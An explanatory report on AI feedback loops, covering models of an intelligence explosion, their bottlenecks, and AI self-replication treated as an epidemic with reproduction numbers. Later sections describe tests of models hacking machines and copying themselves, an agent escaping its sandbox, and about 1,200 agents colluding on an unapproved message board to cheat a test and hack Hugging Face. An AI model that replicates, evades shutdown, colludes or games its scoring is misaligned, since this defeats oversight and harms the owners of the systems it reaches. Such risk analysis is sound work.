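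Naam (2026) argues the opposite in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that AI helps to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts the gain between 0.1 and 0.2. He also argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that there was no sign of runaway acceleration.

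Naam wrote this in September. METR's report weakens his last point, at least for Anthropic, because the acceleration is clearest in models he could not have seen. It also makes his estimate of the gain harder to defend. With steady inputs, a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.11 to 1.25, well below METR's figure. To keep his estimate, he would have to show that something other than feedback caused most of the speedup, or that the index greatly exaggerates it.

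Growing spending on computing power is the obvious candidate explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for a jump in capabilities in the spring of 2026. One was that Anthropic had built a bigger model, Mythos. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger. If the computing power used to train it had also risen fivefold, that alone would have added about 10 points to the index. Anthropic could not repeat such a jump every few months. Todd thought a research feedback loop was a less likely explanation.

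METR has since seen Anthropic's training data and ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration over the whole year. It has not publicly ruled out spending on research itself, including the cost of running AI researchers. Suppose running AI made up an average of 10% of OpenAI's research spending over those six months. OpenAI's hundredfold increase would then have raised its research effort by a factor of 100^0.1, or about 1.6, even with no improvement in the models. Ordinary growth, at a tripling per year, would have raised it by a factor of about 1.7 in the same time.

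Similar growth at Anthropic would count towards METR's 80%, because it is research done by AI. It would add little to the gain, which depends on how much help better models provide. It also could not last long, because a share of computing power that has already grown 100-fold and now exceeds 1% would pass 100% if it did so again. People who attribute the progress to spending would have to show that Anthropic's use of AI agents grew in this way and that progress slows once that use levels off. METR had the spending data that would help to test this.

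Chan and 21 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, take a position between Cotra's and Naam's. They conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They argue that once AI does all of the research, the outcome depends almost entirely on the return to research, *r*, because more efficient AI directly means more researchers. If *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

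These values of *r* describe past AI research, done by people, and the authors call the data limited and the modelling assumptions stylised. Even if *r* is 1.2, the gain today can be well below one because AI does only part of the work, as the 0.68 in the table shows. Supporting the tenfold figure would require evidence that the return stays above one at the scale of the largest models and as the easy discoveries run out. Estimating that return requires knowing how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this.

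## What could hold the research loop below its critical point, or end it?

The gain of the research loop is the product of three responses: how strongly capability responds to efficiency, research effort to capability, and new improvements to research effort. A shortage that weakens any one of them lowers the gain. If the responses are 1.2, 1 and 1, and a lack of computing power for experiments cuts the second to 0.7, the gain drops from 1.2 to 0.84.

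### Computing power for experiments

Researchers mostly learn whether an idea works by training a model with it. Experiments took up 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI can add ideas without adding the computing power to test them, so research effort would rise less as capability improves.

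Suppose a laboratory's staff produce 100 ideas a month and its computers can test 100. AI then raises the number of ideas to 1,000. If every idea needs its own test, the laboratory still gets 100 results, and thinking and experiments are complements. But if AI can pick out the most promising ideas, or answer some questions by reasoning alone, more thinking makes up for a shortage of experiments, and the two are substitutes. The elasticity of substitution between them is below one if they are complements and above one if they are substitutes.

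The table shows total research effort as a multiple of its starting level, with computing power held fixed and given the same weight as labour.

| Labour, human and AI | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of AI labour can more than double research effort. This limit can determine whether the loop passes its critical point. In an earlier example, AI did all the research, the direct elasticity was 0.6 and progress rose with the square root of labour, for a total of 1.1. That total assumes that labour can substitute for experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of exactly one and equal weights, the total is 0.85. If labour and experiments are complements, the total falls towards the direct elasticity of 0.6. An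 explosion would then need a direct elasticity above one, in which case a fixed human staff could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible.

An estimate based on the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 puts the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought so much more of it that pay fell as a share of their spending, as expected when computing power can replace researchers.

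A second version of the calculation counts large experiments instead of computing power. A useful test may need a model close in size to the company's largest, so experiments get more expensive as models grow. Counted this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than pay, yet companies still spent a growing share on experiments and a shrinking share on pay, so they probably can't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

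The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and none measures research computing power directly. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The Epoch AI estimate suggests that experiments used far more computing power than training did. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time. But if the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate also falls to 0.89, slightly on the complements' side of one, when the price of computing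 power is calculated differently.

The main reply is that small experiments may replace large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size predicted full-size results, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a one-off improvement of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but a limit that will matter at a hundred times today's AI labour may not be visible yet. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more easily, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

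### Computing power for training

Better algorithms might also need ever larger training runs to show their value. This would weaken the link from efficiency to capability.

An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the components of a small modern model one at a time with older versions and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. These changes included the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Together they reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

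Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold for an easy performance target and 29-fold for a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, it was 352-fold. A later correction to how developers divide computing power between model size and data added a factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the progress they could reconstruct. Both changes help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

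A laboratory whose training budget stopped growing might get much less from its discoveries than past progress suggests. The estimated gain of 0.56 is based on the assumption that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling the computing power used for training. If doubling efficiency raised capability only half as much, the gain would be 0.28.

The estimated return to research might also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same improvement, which makes them twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by 63% a year even though nobody has discovered anything new, while their efficiency relative to the ordinary transformer stays constant. Some of the progress that forecasters credit to researchers may therefore have come from training budgets, which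 grew about fourfold a year for notable models.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual way of modelling efficiency is wrong for this reason, and give an extreme alternative in which capability is the training budget multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and the budget. With a budget of 100, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it again to 200 adds nothing unless the budget grows too.

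They reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because growing budgets gave them little reason to look for others. An AI system told to improve itself with fixed computing power would look for different ones, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested how much progress such a search would bring.

The findings make it harder to rely on small experiments. A laboratory that compared the two designs only at the smallest scale would have seen an 8-fold advantage instead of one of several hundred-fold, and some valuable algorithms might look worse than their rivals at that scale. But the largest transformer in the tests had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The tests also left out training data selection, reinforcement learning and everything since 2023, which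 account for much of the recent progress.

### More and better chips

Both of these limits depend on computing power being scarce. AI could help to design better chips and, with robots, to build more of them, which would add two more loops. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates a return, *r*, for each loop once AI does all the work in it. As with the return to research, progress accelerates if *r* is above one.

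| Loop | Return *r* | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | |
| Better chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| More chip production | Robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The returns add up, so software at 0.7 and chip technology at 0.6 would accelerate together, because their sum is above one, even though neither could alone. For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical return of about 5 for all inputs, which becomes 3 if human thinking was 60% of those inputs. It doubles this to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, then lowers it to 4 because discoveries get harder. The estimate falls further because experts think current chips are nearing physical limits. For production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build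 twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design pushes the return above one.

The percentages are judgements, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also concern whether progress would accelerate, not how soon. Ord estimates that one cycle of some hardware loops, such as designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, takes decades, which is too slow to relieve a shortage that appears next year.

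For now, computing power is growing quickly even without these loops. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure that the world's stock of AI chips multiplies about 3.3-fold a year, a rate at which it would grow 100-fold in under four years. Revenue from AI can also pay for more chips, which creates another loop. But growth on this scale depends on electricity, capital and public consent. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

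A shortage of chips can also delay the use of new abilities without changing the gain. In one of Burtsev's simulations, moving from AGI to ASI takes 100 times as much computing power, and the supply of computing power grows by 28% a year. If supply is eight times what is needed when AGI arrives, it causes no delay, and ASI follows after about 12 years. If supply is only twice what is needed, ASI arrives nearly 16 years after AGI.

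### Data

If good training data ran short, gains in efficiency would add less to capability. The evidence on whether this will happen is thin and mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay in which Beren Millidge argued that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better-filtered web text and the expensive material used in later stages of training. They also cite work finding that new algorithms mostly get more out of the same data, in which case data would not run short.

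Filtering web data seems to give a one-time boost. Gundlach and colleagues report that most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, so a lab that already uses a good one has limited room to improve. Data for later training is different, because AI systems can help create practice tasks and check the answers.

Data may limit the research loop less than it limits other AI abilities, because computers can check the results of many AI research tasks, such as whether a program runs faster. Many other kinds of work rely on knowledge that is unspoken or depends on context, and Ord points out that existing data lacks a great deal of it.

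### Human judgement

If people must still choose research directions or approve results, their time limits how much extra research effort a better model adds. AI labour working alone can also run out of useful things to do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, apparently because they had used up the easy improvements.

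This suggests that running more copies of the same model does little for research once the easy discoveries have been made. It doesn't show what a better model would do with the same budget, and the agents' results come from a single run.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. However much AI improves that step, the total cost can't fall below $50 million, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other step.

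Burtsev describes a related problem with χ, the share of AI's potential contribution that reaches the next model. Human review may keep up when AI produces ten results a week but fall behind when it produces a thousand, which lowers χ as AI becomes more productive. However, AI could take over judgement and review as well, and Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with people's suggests that the need for human judgement is already becoming less of a limit.

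### The time needed to train a successor

A laboratory needs time to train and test the next model, however good its research becomes. This slows the loop without weakening any of its links, so it can't hold the gain below one.

The delay only limits how fast small improvements compound. AI might shorten the delay by speeding up its own training, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that it could approach zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that organises its own work, but they would probably run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself changed too.

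Ord thinks an explosion might therefore go through three phases. At first, AI shortens each cycle of the research loop and growth speeds up. Then the cycle becomes as short as it can get, and growth continues at a constant, very high rate. Finally, ability levels off near some ceiling.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Algorithms get harder to improve as research advances, which works against the loop. The evidence for this is good, because Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI show the same pattern as in farming and semiconductors.

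But estimates of past returns to research fall on both sides of 1. Forethought lists estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. After allowing for limited experiments, it gives a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for AI software today. So even with full automation, increasing difficulty might or might not hold the loop below its critical point.

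Difficulty can also end a period of amplification that has already begun. Burtsev assumes that any research approach has a most that it can achieve, *X*, and that progress gets harder as ability, *x*, approaches it:

σ = β / (*X* − *x*)

Here β sets how quickly the difficulty rises. With Burtsev's values of 2 for β and 1 for *X*, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway and 20 when nine tenths of the possible progress has been made. The reproduction number R_AI is the strength of the feedback divided by σ, so R_AI must eventually fall below one unless the feedback grows without limit. Burtsev calls the distance still to go the runway.

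| Feedback strength *a* | Ability at which R_AI rises above one | Ability at which it falls back below one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | – |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 6 | Above one from the start | 0.67 |
| 15 | Above one from the start | 0.87 |

Amplification ends well before AGI (0.5 on this scale) when *a* is 3, lasts beyond AGI when *a* is 6, and lasts beyond ASI (0.8) when *a* is 15.

What such numbers mean for real systems depends on how long the runway is. Burtsev's scale is logarithmic, so if the whole runway were a thousandfold fall in the cost of doing research tasks, reaching 0.67 would mean about a hundredfold fall. If the whole runway were a millionfold fall, it would mean about a ten-thousandfold fall. Nobody knows which runway length is closer to the truth, if either is. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the starting AI's own weaknesses, the physical limits of silicon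 chips and the limits of intelligence. He warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence.

A new approach can also create more room for improvement. Suppose *a* is 6 and ability has reached 0.8, where R_AI is 0.6 and small gains fade. If a discovery raises *X* from 1 to 1.5, σ drops from 10 to about 2.9 and R_AI rises to 2.1. Burtsev therefore expects there could be several bursts of amplification, each using up the opportunities opened by a new idea.

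A short burst could still matter a great deal, because after amplification ends, a laboratory keeps the ability it has gained. In the simulation with *a* at 3, R_AI barely exceeds one, but AGI arrives 11 years earlier than it would without feedback, partly because of the lead gained while R_AI was above one. Cunningham and colleagues add that several generations of progress in a short time would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Ord notes that a developer only a few months ahead of a rival could open a large gap in ability.

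### Which limits have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for ideas getting harder to find, because it comes from many industries over many decades. This evidence makes an eventual slowdown likely, but it can't show that the loop will stay below its critical point.

Computing power for training ranks second. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments that reveal a specific flaw in the usual estimates, but the experiments covered older methods and small models. It is still an open question whether researchers could find good algorithms for a fixed budget.

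Computing power for experiments ranks third. It could be the most decisive limit, since strong complementarity between computing power and research labor would rule out an explosion from software alone under almost any other assumptions. But the only two direct estimates contradict each other, and both rely on the same guess about how companies divide their computing power.

Human judgement clearly limits research today. It ranks fourth because evidence about current models is a weak guide to later ones, and models are improving at the decisions that people still make. Data ranks last because the case for it consists mostly of arguments about what kinds of data will matter.

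Training a successor almost certainly takes some minimum time, but that minimum would only slow a loop whose gain is above one, so it doesn't fit into this ranking.

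## Could AI systems that copy themselves spread like an epidemic?

The research loop requires each model to help build a better one, but a population of AI systems could also grow without any improvement if running copies set up new copies of the same model faster than people shut them down. Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up these copies without human help. The gain of this loop is the reproduction number, which is the average number of new copies each copy sets up.

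*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a member of an AI population as an active system that can help to add more members. By this definition, an AI system that copies its weights to another computer hasn't added a member until a model is running there and can help make further copies.

### Copying against shutdown

The simplest model is a birth-death process. Each copy has a constant chance per unit of time of starting another copy and a constant chance of ending, regardless of its age or how many other copies exist.

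Suppose a copy runs for 15 days on average and starts another copy every 20 days on average. The reproduction number is 15 / 20 = 0.75. One copy then leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 copies, including itself, before the line dies out. If copies run for 30 days instead, the reproduction number is 30 / 20 = 1.5 and the population can grow.

In general, let each copy start new copies at a rate *b* per day and end at a rate *d* per day. The expected population *N* follows

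d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *d*)*N*

so it grows if *b* is larger than *d*, which is the same as *b*/*d* > 1. The ratio *b*/*d* is the reproduction number. With *b* at 1/20 and *d* at 1/30, the population grows by 1/60 a day and doubles about every 42 days.

Even then, the first copy may end before it has started another. Let *x* be the probability that a line begun by one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either shutdown, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*) = 0.4, or the start of a second copy, with probability 0.6. After a shutdown the line is over. After a successful copy there are two lines, and both have to die out, which happens with probability *x*². Therefore

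*x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and for a growing population the smaller one is correct. In general, the smaller solution is one divided by the reproduction number. A line with a reproduction number of 1.5 still dies out two thirds of the time if it begins with a single copy. If it begins with ten, the chance of dying out is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

| Average running time | Reproduction number | Average copies in the whole line | Doubling time | Chance that a line from one copy dies out |
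|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.5 | 2 | – | 100% |
| 15 days | 0.75 | 4 | – | 100% |
| 19 days | 0.95 | 20 | – | 100% |
| 21 days | 1.05 | no limit | 291 days | 95% |
| 30 days | 1.5 | no limit | 42 days | 67% |
| 60 days | 3 | no limit | 21 days | 33% |

One line of copies dying out is therefore weak evidence that the reproduction number is below one. At a reproduction number of 1.5, almost two thirds of lines have ended after a year, but the survivors average about 1,300 copies, which brings the average over all lines to about 440.

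The two-thirds figure also assumes that shutdowns happen at random. If every copy ran for exactly 30 days, the reproduction number would still be 1.5, but the chance of dying out would be 42%. The critical point is the same in both cases.

People can keep a population going below the critical point by releasing new copies. Suppose they release ten a month, each copy runs for 15 days, and the reproduction number is 0.75. Each release then leads to four copies on average, including the original, so about 20 are running at any time. If the releases stop, the population halves roughly every 42 days.

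### Why no level of ability fixes the critical point

Crawley and Tanaka break the reproduction number into parts. Each member of the population repeatedly tries to add new members. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds κ (kappa) new members on average, and a fraction μ (mu) of existing members is lost during the time an attempt takes. The population grows if κ*q* is larger than μ, so the critical success probability is

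*q*_crit = μ / κ

In the earlier example, each attempt takes five days, succeeds 25% of the time and adds one copy, so a copy could start another every 20 days. If copies run for 15 days, a third of them end during each attempt, and the critical success probability is 33%. If they run for 30 days, a sixth end, and the critical probability is 17%. A model that succeeds 25% of the time is therefore below the critical point in the first environment and above it in the second.

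| Average running time | Critical success rate if a success adds one copy | If it adds three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 100% | 33% |
| 15 days | 33% | 11% |
| 30 days | 17% | 6% |
| 60 days | 8% | 3% |

How long a copy runs depends partly on its skill, but also on how closely hosting companies watch their machines and how quickly they act. How many copies a successful attempt adds depends on how much computing power the AI system has gained.

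The spread of copies also depends on the price of computing power. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the smaller models that copied themselves needed hardware that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 for 30 days. A larger one needed hardware at $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,600 to $5,800 for 30 days. Suppose copies have to pay for their computing power and the price doubles. If each copy then needs 40 days instead of 20 to afford another, a reproduction number of 1.5 falls to 0.75, even though the model is as capable as before.

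A similar calculation applies to behaviour that spreads between agents that are already running. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a reproduction number as the number of other agents a misbehaving agent passes work to before it returns to normal, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the behaviour. If an agent passes work to six others and each has a 20% chance of adopting the behaviour, the reproduction number is 1.2. An operator can lower it to 0.6 without changing the model by halving the number of agents that receive work. The paper treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment, because a benchmark of harmful behaviour can't measure it.

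### When copies help each other

The birth and death model assumes that copies work alone. If they cooperate, a larger population may succeed more often, so the reproduction number rises with the number of copies. Ecologists call an extreme form of this the strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks if it is below a certain size and grows if it is larger.

Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to replace its losses. They assume that each doubling of the group removes about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure, so the group reaches 20% at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might conclude that the model was safe at any scale.

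The critical size is very sensitive to the other numbers. The same formula gives a critical size of only about 90 for a group of 16 that succeeds 15% of the time. If better defences raise the required success rate from 20% to 25%, a group that starts with a 10% success rate has a critical size of about 2,900.

Some evidence supports the general shape of the curve. Crawley and Tanaka cite tests on reproducing software in which success rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of up to 16 agents, although the company ran about 10,000 at once on a famous mathematical problem. Nobody has measured how a group's success at adding new agents changes with its size.

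The model also assumes that a joint success lets every member add new members, so that 1,000 agents gain a hundred times as much from it as ten do. That could be true if the group found a way into a very large pool of computing power. If each success gave the group only 20 machines, however many agents took part, growth would stop early. For example, with a 20% chance of success, the group would gain an average of four machines per attempt. If it also lost a tenth of its members between attempts, it would level off at 40 agents.

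### What would end the growth

A population of AI copies can't keep growing without more machines to run on. Suppose there are 3,000 suitable machines, each with room for one copy, and the reproduction number is 1.5 when nearly all of them are free. As copies fill the machines, free ones become harder to find. Growth stops when two thirds of the machines are free, because the reproduction number has then fallen to 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. The population then stays at about 1,000 copies, as long as any machine that defenders clear can be taken over again.

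If defenders instead repair every machine they clear, so that no copy can return, the copies spread like an epidemic with lasting immunity. They reach about 58% of the machines at some point, the same share as in the earlier epidemic example. But no more than about 190 machines run a copy at once, and the copies eventually disappear.

Detection could stop the population of copies from growing before it runs short of machines. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each agent's risk of discovery stays the same as the population grows, but they point out that larger populations may be easier to detect. In the earlier example, each copy starts another every 20 days and runs for an average of 30. If easier detection cut that average to 20 days, each copy would start only one other on average, and the population would stop growing.

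Defenders could also act together to remove most copies at once. If they removed 99% of 1,000 copies but changed nothing else, the remaining ten would have only a 1.7% chance of dying out, and on average the population would return to 1,000 in about nine months. If they instead removed no copies but permanently cut the running time from 30 days to 15, the population would shrink, but it would take the same nine months to fall from 1,000 to ten. If they did both, the ten remaining copies would lead to only about 40 copies in total, including themselves, before the population died out.

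How hard this would be depends on what the copies run on. If they all use one company's model through its online service, the company can stop many of them at once by closing their accounts. The birth and death model leaves this out because it treats each shutdown as a separate event. A company can't do this to copies that run on downloaded weights, and Air and colleagues stress that defenders would have to disable each one separately.

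### Von Neumann's critical size

The idea of a threshold for machines that reproduce is older than modern AI. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can produce offspring at least as complex as they are. His answer, quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), was that there is "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, he thought, machines could build others more complex than themselves, and the process could become explosive.

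Von Neumann described this complexity as the ability to do difficult things, but he did not define it precisely. He also worked out that a self-reproducing machine would need a description of itself. The machine would follow the description to build its offspring, then copy the description into the offspring so that the offspring could reproduce too.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built a small working version of this scheme. A tiny language model writes a text that is both the program for training its successor and the material the successor learns. Over three generations of 20 offspring each, 43 of the 60 were exact copies, and the other 17 had errors, all of them fatal. A model with this failure rate would need about 1.4 offspring on average to replace itself.

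When Hintze trained a successor to a small language model on that model's output, the successor learned the description almost perfectly but only part of the original's knowledge. Von Neumann's term for this kind of reproduction is degenerative. An AI system that copies its weight file avoids this loss because the copy is exact.

Von Neumann's threshold covers only what a machine can build. He imagined a container with a practically unlimited supply of parts floating in it and nobody trying to remove the machines. A machine above his critical size can reproduce, but whether a population of such machines grows depends on how scarce resources are and whether anyone shuts the machines down.

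### What the tests have found

The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, made this ability a topic in AI testing in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", which it defined to include acquiring resources. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for this ability. In 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which, as Air and colleagues describe it, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. Both works are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed a great deal.

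The British government's AI Security Institute has tracked the separate skills the longest. Its RepliBench tests have 20 parts, with tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing a financial service's identity checks. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these parts, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

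The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at setting up a copy on the new machine and keeping access to it. Because replication requires every step, uneven success rates make it less likely than even ones with the same average. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four steps completes all four 13% of the time. One that succeeds 90% of the time at two steps and 30% at the other two completes all four only 7% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute considered the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

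In another test, reported in *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) counted replication only if it could persist and work on different kinds of computer systems. They found significant obstacles to persistence, such as models losing track of earlier information and having difficulty making decisions when several agents were involved.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence for the first time. An agent had to break into another computer in a test environment and leave a working AI model running there. Commercial models have no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model from the Qwen family instead. The results for Anthropic's models were:

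| Model | Released | Runs in which it gained full access | Runs that left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 of 36 | 29 (81%) |

The samples are small, but the increase is much too large to be due to chance. It came entirely from getting better at setting up the copy, since even the oldest of these models got into the machine every time. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its success rate over all runs was 15%.

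Open models copied themselves, with lower success rates. A model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and a newer model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33%. Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies. The larger model's success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, it would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries. The smaller model copied itself from one machine to three others in turn, in under three hours and without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment.

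### From a copy to a population

These experiments come closer to measuring a reproduction number than the earlier tests did, but they leave out most of what determines it. Every target had a single simple weakness and none of the defences that real systems would have. The agents also did not have to find their targets, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because few computers on the internet are both powerful enough and vulnerable.

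Whether copies spread depends heavily on how often each one finds a suitable machine. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. By a rough calculation, a copy that runs for ten days, makes an attempt every hour and succeeds 6% of the time would start about 14 new copies, a reproduction number far above that of most diseases. But this assumes that each copy finds a new undefended machine every hour. If it finds a suitable machine only once every 20 days, the reproduction number is 0.03. With the same model and defences, the reproduction number reaches 1, the threshold for sustained spread, when a copy finds a suitable machine about every 14 hours. No published test measures how often copies find such machines.

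Ten days may also be too long a running time. An owner might notice an AI model's heavy use of expensive hardware sooner than they would notice a quiet intruder, and defenders would look harder once they knew about such copies. However, the models in the tests used general-purpose tools and were not trained for the task, so the success rates may underestimate what a determined group could achieve.

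### Did the agents in the 2026 incidents copy themselves?

In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and reached systems they were not supposed to access. Claude Mythos Preview escaped from an isolated environment and exploited real security flaws, but Air and colleagues say the incident involved no weight copying or replication.

The largest incident took place in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on their test, and they then worked together for days to make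 the scoring system accept it.

Crawley and Tanaka class this as recruitment of AI systems that are already running, which also counts as growth in their model. But if a company started all the agents itself, recruitment ends when those agents run out, and the company can stop them all. As far as is known, the agents were trying to get a better score, which did not require lasting copies elsewhere. In October, three months after the attack, Crawley and Tanaka said that nobody had yet observed a self-sustaining expansion of AI agents.

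The incident therefore gives no evidence of lasting self-copying. An agent may still have started a copy somewhere, since *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the attack. The incident does show that large numbers of agents can cooperate on an attack without instructions to do so. The model with a critical population size depends on that kind of cooperation.

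### The case that replication matters less than it seems

Replication adds copies without making any of them more capable, and AI companies can already run many copies. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 1.5, a surviving line would take about 16 months to reach 10,000 copies, which is about how many agents OpenAI ran at once for a single mathematical problem. If AI agents do serious damage, they may do it from inside a company's own systems, where they don't need to reproduce first.

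Hintze adds two reasons for doubting the comparison with a disease. First, current models are so large and expensive to run that their spread would be easy to detect. Second, exact copies can't evolve. A virus can become more contagious because its offspring differ slightly and the most contagious ones spread furthest, but copies of a weight file are identical, so natural selection can't favor one over another.

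There is also little sign that AI systems tend to copy themselves unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Models have tried to copy themselves in other experiments, but mostly when researchers gave them a reason to. Air and colleagues mention one experiment in which over half of the models tried when they were under operational pressure and had the means.

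Some of these points are weaker than they look. Agents that can't evolve can still learn from experience, share what they find or switch to a newer open model. Agents also don't need a motive to spread if people release them on purpose, which Air and colleagues consider a separate threat that needs less from the AI. The argument about size applies to the largest models, but in their tests a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself more often than one over four times as large, and it needed only one graphics processor.

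The comparison with company-run agents also leaves out how hard the copies would be to shut down. A company can switch off 10,000 of its own agents in a moment, but removing even 1,000 copies from machines with many different owners would require those owners to find them and then keep the reproduction number below one.

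## Could AI agents earn enough to pay for their own growth?

Copies of an AI system that break into other people's computers run for free, but only until someone finds them. If an agent rents computers instead, the computers' owner has little reason to shut it down while it pays. If it earns more than it costs to run, it can spend the profit on more copies, which would make resource acquisition a feedback loop.

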